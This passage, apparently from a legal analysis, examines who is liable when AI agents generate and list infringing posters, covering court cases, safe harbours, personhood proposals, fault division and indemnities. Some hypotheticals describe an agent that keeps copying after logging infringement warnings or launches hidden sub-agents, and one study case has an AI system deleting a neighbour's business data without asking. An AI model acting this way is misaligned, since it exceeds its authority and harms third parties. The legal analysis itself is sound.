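Getty's one remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The judge rejected it because the model doesn't store the photographs, but the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. The Munich court reached the opposite result for lyrics, perhaps partly because GEMA had shown its works being reproduced nearly word for word. Even if a model contains no copy, the service can still be liable for the copy it makes on request, so Getty's defeat doesn't rule out the argument about outputs.

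Two Chinese cases over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, show where the line between direct and secondary responsibility might fall. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that let users generate pictures from prompts. The site sent the prompts to another company's image model, but the court still held that the operator had directly infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and told the operator to filter keywords so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce Ultraman. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator hadn't trained the model.

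In the Hangzhou case, users of a platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained small add-on models on them, which other users could then run. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform was not a direct infringer, because users had supplied the character. But it was liable for contributing to the infringement, which was obvious and which the platform should have known about and acted on. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024, with damages of 30,000 yuan.

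It makes sense to hold a service directly liable when its own system supplies the character, and liable for carelessness when a user brings the character in. Only the first rule would currently work in the United States, because "should have known" no longer establishes contributory liability after *Cox*. The Guangzhou ruling also bears on deployers, since a shop-software firm that connects its customers to another company's image service looks much like the website operator in that case.

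The EU's highest court has received the same question in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian press publisher complains that Google's chatbot repeated part of one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing an article when the user's instruction refers to it. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the case was pending when the Munich court ruled. A yes would bind courts in every member state, so it would matter much more than the regional judgment in Munich.

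### Notice and takedown for hosting platforms

Since 1998, Section 512 of the Copyright Act has given American hosting platforms a safe harbour. If they meet certain conditions, copyright owners can't collect damages from them for infringing material that users store on their sites.

1. The marketplace registers a contact for complaints with the Copyright Office, and adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.
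2. The studio sends a notice that identifies the protected work and the listing, states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swears that the sender acts for the copyright owner.
3. The marketplace promptly removes the listing and tells the shop owner.
4. The owner can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
5. The marketplace puts the listing back within 10 to 14 business days, unless the studio sues the owner first.

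The marketplace doesn't have to search for infringing listings, but it must act without waiting for a notice if it knows of one or if the infringement is obvious. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Courts generally require more control than the power to delete listings, because every host has that power. Even if a host falls outside the safe harbour, the studio still has to prove its case.

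The procedure suits a marketplace that receives a poster from an agent, because the marketplace stores something that someone else supplied. But it assumes the seller knows where the material came from. The shop owner would have to swear that removing a picture was a mistake without knowing how the agent got it, and the agent can't swear to anything. The repeat-infringer policy fits awkwardly too. If each shop posts through its own account, the agent's errors are spread over hundreds of sellers, so no seller collects enough complaints to attract attention. If the developer posts for everyone through one account, a few bad posters could get that account closed for all the developer's customers.

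The safe harbour fits a service that generates pictures much less well.

| What the safe harbour assumes | Marketplace hosting the poster | Image service generating the poster |
|---|---|---|
| A user supplies the material | Yes, through the seller's account | Only the prompt comes from outside |
| A notice can point to a location | Yes, the listing's address | Not until the picture exists, and by then the agent has its own copy |
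| Removal ends the problem | For that listing | No, because the next request can produce a new picture |
| The user can contest the removal | Yes | Hardly, if the service refused before making anything |

The safe harbour in Section 512 covers material stored "at the direction of a user". An owner who asked for a science-fiction poster did not direct anyone to store a film character. Midjourney still claims the safe harbour, and objects that the studios never sent notices with the addresses of specific pictures. This argument has some merit for its Explore page, a public gallery of pictures that subscribers have generated, because Midjourney acts partly as a host there. It has very little merit for generation, because deleting every picture of Darth Vader that the studios could find would not have stopped Midjourney from producing more.

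### What Cox leaves of the incentive to comply

A safe harbour gives companies a reason to meet its conditions only if they could be liable without it. Sony argued in *Cox* that section 512 would be pointless if providers weren't liable for serving known infringers. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had created a defence in section 512 and had not widened liability (Mayer Brown, 2026). Justice Sotomayor objected that the new rule leaves providers much less reason to comply. She is right about companies like Cox, which only carry traffic and now have little use for the defence.

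Hosts have better reasons to keep removing material when they receive notices. They store and display the copy, so a studio may sue them directly, and vicarious liability is unchanged. If a court finds a host liable, ignored notices can make the infringement look wilful and raise the damages. The early ruling against Twitter suggests that a host that acts on notices is safer than one that ignores them. Most large hosts already have removal systems, and abandoning them would annoy the companies whose films and music they want to license.

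*Cox* has made the direct infringement claim more important for image services. If the court in *Midjourney* decides that subscribers make the copies, vicarious liability would be the main legal risk left for a service that avoids advertising other people's characters.

The EU puts more pressure on platforms. Its Digital Services Act protects hosts that act on notices, much as section 512 does. But Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing sites responsible for what users upload unless the sites have tried to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. Separate takedown duties apply to sexual images made without consent.

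### When the request comes from an agent

An image service usually receives a line of text and a key that identifies the paying account. The account may belong to the agent's developer, who uses it for thousands of shops. So the service may not know that software wrote the request, which shop it was for, or whether that shop has a licence.

Suppose two shops use the same agent, and both name the same film character in their requests. One sells official merchandise under a contract with the studio, and the other has no rights to the character. The service receives identical prompts from the same developer account, so it can't single out the shop without rights. Blocking the account would cut off both shops and all of the developer's other customers.

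Supporters of this view reply that an output filter needs none of this information. Software compares the finished picture with the characters it has learned to recognise and withholds a match, whether a person or a machine asked and whatever words they used. Screening the picture also works where screening the prompt fails, as in the unnamed variant, where no prompt contains a name to block. Disney and Universal say that other AI services already screen both prompts and pictures. How well such filters work and how often image models need them are separate questions. The Midjourney case may produce relevant evidence, because the court has allowed some discovery on technological safeguards, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*.

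But copyright depends on facts that a filter ignores. Only the licensed shop's poster is lawful, even if the two shops' pictures are identical. Fair use can also depend on what happens after the service has made the picture, such as whether a reviewer puts it beside a critique of the film or somebody prints it on mugs. With an agent, the user may not yet have decided on a use when the picture is made. A filter that blocks every match will therefore refuse licensees and some critics and parodists. It also won't protect a little-known illustrator whose drawings aren't on its list.

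That objection is serious, but it isn't enough to clear Midjourney. American courts have refused to let a business that makes copies for money rely on its customers' fair use. In a 1996 case, a commercial copy shop in Michigan had bound excerpts from books into course packs for students. The shop argued that the students could have made the copies themselves, but a federal appeals court held that the shop's copying wasn't fair use. An image service that sells pictures could face the same result, at least if a court decides that the service makes the copies. The copy shop's staff clearly made the copies in that case, so the volition dispute has to be settled before the ruling can be applied to an image service.

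Licences are easier to accommodate than fair use. A studio could give each licensed shop a credential that the shop's agent passes along with every request, and the image service could then allow the studio's character for that shop alone. An agent's statement that the shop has a licence would be much less reliable, because the service can't check it and the agent could be mistaken. Nobody issues credentials to parodists, and a service that is liable for every picture has little reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

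## The view that the agent itself should count as the wrongdoer

Anyone who holds the shop owner, the agent developer or the image service liable for the poster has to explain why that party should answer for a character it did not choose. Michael Goodyear, a professor at New York Law School, instead argues that if the software determined what the picture looked like, the law should call the software the infringer and then decide separately whether any person did something wrong.

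### Goodyear's proposal

Goodyear's essay in Issues in Science and Technology is about generative AI in general. His argument has five steps.

1. Volition identifies the direct infringer, and it depends on who caused the copy.
2. Sometimes a person clearly caused it. A user may have worked to get around the safeguards, or a developer may have released a system that infringes almost every time.
3. Usually no person did. The user supplies a prompt and the developer supplies the infrastructure, but the expression takes shape inside the system, and neither of them can predict or explain it.
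4. The court should therefore treat the AI system as an artificial legal person and name it as the direct infringer.
5. The user and the developer are liable only as secondary infringers, for what they knew about or encouraged.

Goodyear doesn't expect the software to pay damages. The fiction that it is the wrongdoer supplies the direct infringer that secondary liability requires, and it protects people who behaved properly from strict liability. He mentions employers as an example of people who are liable for someone else's wrongs, but he rejects applying their strict liability to AI.

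He also thinks automatic liability would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Meta because newcomers couldn't bear the risk. He expects it to deter little infringement, since developers lack precise control over outputs. The deterrence argument is weaker, because a developer that can't control each picture can still filter many of them, as the Guangzhou court told the website operator to do in the Ultraman case.

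### Notice-and-revision

Goodyear, writing before *Cox*, would apply the old test of knowledge plus material contribution to AI through a duty he calls notice-and-revision. A developer that learns of a specific infringing output would have to take steps to prevent similar ones, and would be liable if it didn't.

If the studio sent the image service a copy of the poster, the service would have to delete that picture and also change its system, perhaps by filtering prompts or screening finished pictures. The duty therefore suits image generation better than ordinary takedown does.

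It is less clear how much a notice should cover. A complaint about one picture might require the service to block the same pose, every picture of the character, or anything that resembles its costume. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on copyright and generative AI, raises the related question of whether a model that infringes once in a million prompts should be treated the same as one that infringes once in ten. If the service had to prevent every later picture of the character, a single notice would make it strictly liable. If it only had to make a reasonable effort, its liability would be a form of negligence, starting when the notice arrived.

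Agents make it harder to send the notice to the right company. The studio sees a shop's listing, and neither the shop nor the marketplace can change the image model. The agent's developer could add a check or switch to another image service, but it can't retrain someone else's model. The studio may need the agent's records to find out which service generated the picture.

Two replies to the essay appeared in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). In one, a management professor at New York University proposes keeping the user responsible and having users run AI output through plagiarism and copyright detectors. Such detectors could have caught the student's borrowed lyrics, but they would be less effective for an obscure drawing.

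The more damaging objection comes from a law professor at the University of Texas. Corporate personality lets people pool their money, but the professor thinks AI personality has no such purpose and calls it a "conceptual scarecrow" that serves only to limit the developer's liability. The professor also thinks notice-and-revision is too weak, because a developer shapes its system long before anyone complains, and that developers should have to take reasonable precautions in the original design. *Unsettled Law* credits a proposal of this kind to Oren Bracha, a law professor at the same university.

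### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang also want courts to focus on the people behind the agent, but without making the agent a legal person. They argue that legal personality can shield developers. Under their approach, Operational Agency, a court would examine how the agent works and treat what it finds as evidence about the humans who built and used it. They match three kinds of evidence to three parts of legal fault.

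- **Goals, as evidence of intent.** A reward function is the score that training pushes a system to increase. If a developer wrote one that favours getting around copyright protection, that is direct evidence of a purpose to infringe. A vaguer goal, such as raising user engagement at any cost, might show only recklessness or carelessness.
- **Predictions, as evidence of foresight.** If the system's own records flagged a probable infringement, the developer can't easily claim that nobody could have expected it.
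- **Safeguards, as evidence of care.** A filter that users can easily get around counts against the developer if a better one was feasible.

For the third kind of evidence, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose checking a poster for known characters costs 2 cents, one poster in 10,000 infringes, and the average loss is $500. The expected loss is 5 cents per poster, so skipping the check is careless, but it would be reasonable if the check cost 10 cents. The burden should also include the cost of wrongly blocking lawful posters, which is much harder to estimate.

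The second part of the proposal is a graph that shows how each party contributed to the harm. Each point is a person, company or AI agent, and each arrow shows who influenced whom. Every arrow has a label for the kind of influence, such as a user's prompt or a developer's design choice, and a weight (Heavy, Moderate or Light) for how much that influence should matter to liability.

Mukherjee and Chang apply the graph to an agent that launches other agents to copy protected material for a market report. In their example, the developer rewarded speed of data collection above legal compliance, the agent continued after logging warnings of probable infringement, and its main safeguard was a simple list of blocked pirate sites. They give the developer's arrow a Heavy weight. The user's arrow is Light if the user merely asked for the report, especially if the product didn't reveal that it had launched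 other agents, and Heavy if the user told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. They assign no blame to the agents. The arrow between the agents shows that the copying followed from the developer's choices and was not a freak event.

The weights are judgements, so two experts could disagree about the same arrow. Mukherjee and Chang accept this, and would let a court use a five-point scale or another method. They suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a Moderate weight, while managers who repeatedly ignored such warnings for commercial reasons would deserve a Heavy one. The graph only organises evidence, so it can't supply a legal claim that the studio lacks. It also doesn't guarantee payment, because nobody is at fault if neither reasonable enquiry nor the system's own predictions would have revealed the risk.

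### Fluid Agency

In another article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that courts can always trace who contributed what. They describe modern agents as stochastic (the same task can produce different steps), dynamic (the agent and its user influence each other) and adaptive (the agent changes its approach to suit the context). They argue that after enough exchanges, nobody can reliably say which parts of the result came from the human and which from the machine.

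They propose functional equivalence, under which the law should treat human and machine contributions alike when it assigns rights and responsibilities, if reasonable record-keeping can't show which is which. They present this as a practical default and don't claim that machines and people have equal moral standing. For ownership, the law would presume that the person who organised the work and approved the result is its author.

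Mukherjee and Chang would place liability for harm on whoever could control the risk in advance. Developers might be strictly liable in high-impact fields, and organisations that deploy agents might be liable more broadly for what the agents do. Companies could reduce their liability by showing that they tested and monitored carefully. For common, smaller harms, Mukherjee and Chang suggest compensation without proof of fault, as the United States already provides for vaccine injuries.

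The poster is a weak example of this problem because its history is short. Records of the owner's task, the agent's request and the resulting picture could show fairly well whether the owner, the agent or neither had named the film. A better example would be a shop whose agent had learned from a year of approved and rejected designs. If the owner had repeatedly picked pictures that resembled one film, and the agent had gradually moved closer to it, neither the last request nor any single approval would explain the infringing poster.

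### Who pays for the unnamed poster

In the variant where no request mentioned the character, Goodyear's rule makes the image model the infringer, because the expression took shape there. If nobody had complained before, the image service didn't know of the problem, and neither the owner nor the agent developer encouraged the infringement, so the studio collects nothing for the making of the poster. If the studio had reported the same character a month earlier and the service had changed nothing, the service would pay.

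The owner may still have to pay for the listing. In Goodyear's example, the student uploads his song to YouTube himself, and a fiction about who wrote the lyrics doesn't obviously cover the upload. An owner who approves the listing is in the same position. If the agent posts without asking, a court that followed Goodyear's reasoning could treat the agent as the distributor too, and the studio might then be unable to collect from anyone until it had sent a notice.

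Operational Agency leads to a different answer because it takes account of what the companies did before the studio complained. The table shows how a court might weigh the arrows, assuming the image service's own tests had shown that generic prompts returned film characters.

| Arrow | Main facts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to agent | Asked for a science-fiction poster | Light |
| Agent developer to agent | Built it to list pictures without checking them or waiting for approval | Moderate |
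| Agent to image model | Sent a request that named no character | None of its own |
| Image service to image model | Trained it on pictures of the character, knew about the problem and didn't screen the results | Heavy |

On these facts, the image service would bear most of the loss and the agent developer some of it, if the law allowed a claim based on carelessness. If the agent had recorded a likely match and listed the poster anyway, the developer's weight would rise to Heavy. If the image service had a good filter that missed this one picture, its weight might fall to Light, and the studio could again receive no compensation.

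### Whether software can be an infringer

Goodyear's third step assumes that if no human determined the expression, no human caused the copy. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and the companies that supply generative AI, uses volition to sort defendants into direct and indirect infringers, not to shield them from liability. Since people can infringe without knowing it, the lack of a deliberate choice doesn't prove that nobody made the copy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that if a court found that neither the user nor the service was the direct infringer, both would escape liability. It proposes choosing between them by analogy and policy, which requires no new legal person.

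Goodyear's fiction would also require a court to attribute volition to the machine in order to excuse people from liability. Chatterjee and Fromer explained in *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019) that copyright law has generally assumed the opposite, that machines lack the volition liability requires. That assumption has helped the companies that run them, including Netcom.

Guy Rub, a law professor quoted on the blog Copyhype, expects courts to revisit volition now that *Cox* has made direct liability more important to copyright owners. In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin (2025) proposes a jury instruction on volition and considers whether a developer's precautions should count. If they did, a careful image service might avoid direct liability without courts having to treat the AI agent as a fictional infringer.

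The wording of the Copyright Act is another obstacle. Under section 501, "anyone" who violates an exclusive right is an infringer, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit read the similar word "whoever" in the hacking statute to mean a person. Federal law defines "whoever" to include both companies and individuals. Section 501 defines "anyone" to include states and their officials, so Congress expanded the word when it wanted to but didn't mention machines.

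Goodyear could fairly reply that "includes" doesn't make the list complete, and that the criminal-law worries behind the Ninth Circuit's reading don't arise in a civil copyright case. But these points show only that the text doesn't rule out Goodyear's reading. After *Cox*, the Supreme Court is unlikely to create a new kind of defendant to expand secondary liability. Operational Agency avoids this objection because Mukherjee and Chang never treat the agent as a person.

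### After Cox

*Cox* removed the legal basis for a notice-and-revision duty. Under that duty, an image service that ignored the studio's letter would be liable because it knew about the infringement and kept contributing to it, but that is no longer enough for liability.

Goodyear's *Infringing Information Architectures* (2024) offers a possible reply. It defines intent as acting, or failing to act, after learning of a particular alleged infringement, when this is substantially certain to further it. An image service that kept drawing the character after the studio's letter might fit that definition. But the Supreme Court named only two ways to prove intent, and this isn't one of them. Goodyear could distinguish Cox, which only carried other people's traffic, from a service that draws each picture itself. That is a good distinction, but it suggests that the service made the copy, which is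 the conclusion his fiction is meant to avoid.

Vicarious liability causes Goodyear a different problem, because it survived *Cox* and doesn't require knowledge. In the unnamed variant, the studio lacked a direct infringer, and the fiction would provide one. The studio could then argue that the image service can control its model and earns money from each picture. If the court agreed, the service would be liable for the first poster, before it received any notice. Goodyear proposed the fiction to protect careful developers, but it could expose them to the automatic liability he wanted to prevent. Carroll's narrower reading of vicarious liability would help him only if courts adopted it.

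The change in the law weakens Operational Agency less, though Mukherjee and Chang also relied on the earlier rule. They argued that an agent's pattern of infringement could prove the knowledge that contributory liability then required. In copyright, the evidence about predictions and safeguards has therefore lost much of its value. Safeguards may still help to show control in a vicarious claim, and a goal that favours infringement could help to prove inducement. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the developer's Heavy weight in their example could support an inducement claim. That is doubtful, because ranking speed above legal compliance is reckless, and recklessness isn't the same as wanting customers to infringe.

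### An infringer with no money

The fictional infringer can't pay, and Goodyear admits that people must be responsible for what it does. But under his rule, they become liable only once they have knowingly contributed to the infringement or encouraged it. The studio bears the loss from everything the system produces before then.

Giving the agent its own money would close that gap. Roman law did something like this when masters let enslaved people manage a fund called the *peculium*. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, creditors could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the transaction. A modern version might require the image service to set aside money that the studio could claim for infringing outputs without proving fault. But this would only make the service strictly liable up to a limit, which a statute could do without calling the model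 a person.

A limit of this kind would also appeal to companies that want to avoid larger claims. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons." EU advisory bodies rejected the idea, warning that it would help people evade liability, and the Commission didn't adopt it. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI personhood. Those laws wouldn't stop Congress from creating a fictional infringer for federal copyright claims, but they would make it much harder to use the same fiction in a state defamation case.

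### What Congress would have to change

To adopt Goodyear's rule safely, Congress would need to say that an AI system's output can infringe even if no person is the direct infringer. It would also need to make notice-and-revision a separate ground of liability, define which later outputs are similar enough to count, and protect companies that comply from vicarious claims. Treating the software as a legal person would then serve little purpose, because Congress could simply make a company liable for failing to fix a problem after notice.

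Operational Agency needs less new law outside copyright, because negligence claims already exist there. For the unnamed poster, Congress would have to create a copyright claim for careless design, as the Texas professor suggests, and state that the claim doesn't depend on finding a human direct infringer. Mukherjee and Chang also want legislatures to require records for high-risk AI systems. Image generators for shops might not count as high-risk, and without a duty to keep records, a developer could weaken the evidence against itself by keeping fewer logs.

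Functional equivalence would need the largest change for copyright, because Congress would have to replace the search for an infringer with strict liability or a compensation fund. A fund could pay the studio for the unnamed poster without a trial over who caused it. Congress would still have to decide which companies contribute and how much the fund pays for an infringing poster, and someone would have to judge whether the picture infringes.

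## The view that liability should be divided by fault, contract and insurance

Several parties helped put the film character on sale, and any of them could have stopped it. The shop owner approved the listing, the agent developer left out a check on finished pictures, and the image service didn't screen what its model produced. If all three were careless, it seems natural to make each pay for its share of the fault.

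Dividing the loss gives every party a reason to take precautions. If only the image service had to pay, the owner would have little reason to look at the listing. The court's division doesn't have to be final, because an image service can promise to cover its customers' losses and any party can buy insurance. On this view, contracts and insurance move the cost to whoever can bear it most cheaply.

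### How shares of fault become money

In the United States, the rules for dividing liability come mostly from state tort law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a $100,000 loss that nobody can split into separate injuries.

Some rules reduce or bar recovery when the victim was also careless. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the victim's share of fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault can recover $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that a few states have kept, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Many states combine the two rules. In some, a victim who is at least 50% at fault recovers nothing. In others the bar starts at 51%, so a victim who is exactly half at fault can still recover half the loss.

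When several defendants are at fault, each owes only its own share under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that defendant can then try to recover the excess from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 51%.

Suppose an author loses $100,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the author, 45% on a person who used an AI system carelessly, and 45% on the company that offers the system.

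| Rules | Author collects if both can pay | Author collects if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000, all from the company |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $45,000, because the company is below the threshold |
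| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

A few percentage points can matter a great deal near a threshold. If the jury moved six points from the user to the company, the company's share would be 51%, and under the 51% rule the author could collect the full $90,000 from the company instead of $51,000. The victim's share can matter in the same way. With a 50% bar, an author recovers $51,000 if 49% at fault but nothing if 50% at fault.

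The employer analogy that Lior proposed for AI agents could also push a company over a state's threshold for joint and several liability. An employer who is liable for an employee's wrong takes on the employee's share of fault as well as its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became jointly and severally liable. If courts treated an agent as its developer's employee, a developer with a modest share of the fault could owe the whole loss.

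### Why the poster doesn't fit these rules

Under the Copyright Act, two or more infringers can be jointly and severally liable for a single award of statutory damages, and the jury doesn't divide fault between them by percentage. If a court found that the owner and the image service had both infringed, the studio could collect the whole award from either. The law is less settled on whether the one that paid could then make the other contribute.

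The bigger problem is that damages can be divided only among parties who are liable. After *Cox*, an agent developer that was merely careless may not be liable in copyright at all. The owner who approved the listing might then owe the full amount, even if everyone agreed that the developer was mostly to blame. Division by fault therefore suits claims under state tort law, such as many defamation and privacy claims, much better than it suits copyright.

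### Colorado's law on developers and deployers

Colorado has written this kind of division into an AI statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home or medical care. If someone sues under state discrimination law over such a decision, the court must allocate fault between the developer and the deployer "based on their relative fault for the violation".

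The statute doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. It also doesn't reduce claimants' damages for their own fault unless existing law already does. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. If an employer buys a tool for scheduling shifts and uses it to reject job applicants, the developer normally isn't liable.

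The law covers discrimination claims and doesn't apply to the poster. Its definition of covered decisions also excludes advertising, marketing and content moderation. But its approach would be easy to adapt. An image service that advertised its pictures as ready for commercial sale would bear a share of the liability when a shop sold one, while a service that offered only private sketches could argue that the shop had exceeded the intended use. A developer could abuse such a rule by declaring almost every profitable use unintended. Colorado's wording limits this because the intended use depends on how the developer marketed and configured the system, as well as on its documents.

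Dividing liability by relative fault also requires evidence. The statute requires developers to tell deployers about known risks and limitations, and requires both to keep records for at least three years. The parties involved in the poster have no comparable duty.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

Even with good records, a jury has to turn the facts into percentages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 US participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and taught them to look for careless conduct that caused the harm and made that kind of harm foreseeable. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving an unintended $100,000 loss.

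- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one with an AI tool and the others with ordinary software, and shares them on a forum. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody can tell which tool made that recording.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man gets an AI-written diet from a friend, who adds his own advice to fast. The man ignores the AI system's warning about kidney conditions, although he knows he has one, and ends up in hospital.
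- **Leaked manuscript.** A novelist emails an unpublished book to a few friends as an ordinary PDF. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trains its system on uploads unless users opt out, and strangers later extract long passages and post them online. The publisher cancels the novelist's contract.
- **Data loss.** Two neighbours share a server for their businesses. One asks an AI system to fix his restaurant's slow website, and it deletes old order data without asking, most of it belonging to the neighbour's electronics shop.

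The last case is closest to the poster, because the user asked for something harmless and the system chose a harmful way to do it.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI system, and the system itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned rules such as joint and several liability and answered again, while an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

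In the first phase, 36% of the participants gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one case. They did so in about 40% of the answers on the leaked manuscript and 37% of those on the data loss, but much less often in the two cases where the company hadn't contributed to the harm. In the data-loss case, one participant gave 65% of the blame to the system because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and none separately to the company.

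When the AI system was no longer an option, its share often went to someone other than the company, though how often depends on the comparison. Three participants gave the same first answer for the manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

| | Author | Company | User | Author could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company took the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
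| If all three took it in proportion to their own shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| What one participant actually answered | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The other two participants' second answers matched the first and second rows. Nguyen and colleagues say blame "leaks" when the victim or user ends up with more of it than in the comparison. Among the answers that had blamed the AI system, this happened in 73% when measured against the first row and 27% when measured against the second.

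Neither measure is obviously the right one. The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should be liable for everything its system does, which is disputed. The 27% figure is based on the usual approach of American courts, which divide the share of a defendant who can't pay among the others in proportion to their fault. The 27% figure is therefore stronger evidence that participants treated victims and users harshly. The 73% figure shows how much victims and users would lose compared with a rule that made the company fully responsible.

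The company's share depended on the case. The researchers wrote the facts of the manuscript case to suggest a division of 45% for the company, 45% for the user and 10% for the author, and the average division in the second phase came close to that. In the fake kidnapping, where nothing linked the company's tool to the scam, the company's share was close to the intended 0%. So participants didn't automatically blame the company with the most money. If a jury treated an agent developer like the company in the manuscript case, the developer would fall below a 51% threshold and owe only its own share.

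### The proposed exception for AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose that when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a loss that can't be divided, they should be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect in full from the company even if jurors had shifted much of the blame from the AI system to a user who couldn't pay. There are precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make careless defendants liable only for their own shares but keep joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. The EU's new product liability rules also make companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage.

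The rule wouldn't help when jurors move the blame to the victim, because the court would still subtract the victim's share. Compared with a baseline in which a company took the AI system's whole share, blame moved to the victim alone in 24% of the answers that had blamed the system. A company that was 5% at fault might also have to pay 90% of the loss, which would be especially hard on a small developer. Nguyen and colleagues accept this drawback because they think the rule would make companies invest more in preventing harm and insuring against it.

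Critics might also worry that jurors would invent a little fault for a wealthy company so that the victim could collect from it. The third phase gives some reassurance, because participants who had learned a rule with a threshold moved across it in only 10 of 258 answers. Some of these moves looked convenient, such as cutting a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, or raising a company's from 10% to 51% by assuming a promise that wasn't in the case. Nobody who crossed a threshold mentioned the money when explaining why. Across all the rules, the instructions made an answer on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely.

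The study's design limits how well its results apply to real trials. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone after reading a paragraph, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. No group gave a second answer with the AI system still available, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. The researchers also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged large changes. Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar recovery, although it couldn't show that the bar was the cause.

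More importantly for agents, none of the cases separates the company that develops the system from the business that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues explain that both are usually companies that can settle their shares of liability by contract. That may be true of two large corporations, but a shop-software firm usually has to accept an AI company's standard terms.

### Promises to cover copyright losses

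Several AI companies now indemnify paying customers against copyright claims, meaning they promise to cover the customers' losses. Anthropic began offering this to business customers of its Claude models in January 2024, according to *IP indemnity*, a blog post by the law firm Proskauer. In *Contracting around AI*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP says Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offer indemnities too, but warns that customers may have to follow product instructions exactly and may have to indemnify the vendor in return.

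OpenAI's *Service terms* (13 November 2026 version) promise to cover claims that a customer's use or distribution of output infringes someone's intellectual property. The promise applies to businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its API and to customers of ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. It has six exclusions, several of which could easily apply to the poster.

| OpenAI doesn't cover the customer if | In the poster case |
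|---|---|
| The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output probably infringed | Most people would recognise a famous film character |
| They disabled, ignored or didn't use OpenAI's filters or other safety features | The developer may have switched off a filter that refused too many posters |
| Someone modified the output or used it with products from elsewhere | The agent adds a title and lists the picture on another company's marketplace |
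| They had no right to use the input | The owner uploads a film still as a model for the poster |
| The claim concerns a trade mark and commercial use of the output | The character's name or image may also be a trade mark |
| The output came from a third party's product | The agent gets the picture from another company's image service |

If OpenAI applied the third exclusion literally, almost every poster that an agent lists on a marketplace would lose coverage. A customer would argue that the exclusion should apply only when the modification or the other product caused the infringement, but the clause has no such limit. The first exclusion is more reasonable, since it gives the owner a reason to look at the picture. But it also means that the promise gives the most protection for little-known drawings that nobody could have recognised and the least for the famous characters that studios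 are most likely to sue over.

Microsoft's promise also has conditions. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who can change a product's standing instructions or safety settings to put in place every safeguard that Microsoft specifies. This suits agents, because customers who can weaken a safeguard lose their cover if they do. Customers also need to know which products the promise covers. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports that in a June 2026 update Microsoft removed, without announcing it, a paragraph confirming that Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, was covered. SAMexpert says that Microsoft had not withdrawn the cover, because the page of required safeguards still listed the tool. In October, Microsoft recorded that it had added Copilot Studio to the wording of some of its terms, but did not explain whether this affected copyright.

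None of these promises binds the studio, which can still sue the owner for the full amount. A promise only lets the owner recover the money afterwards from the company that made it, and only if the owner is that company's customer. When the agent's developer buys pictures through OpenAI's API, OpenAI's promise covers the developer. It doesn't protect the shop unless the developer makes a similar promise in its own terms.

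### When the agent acts on its own

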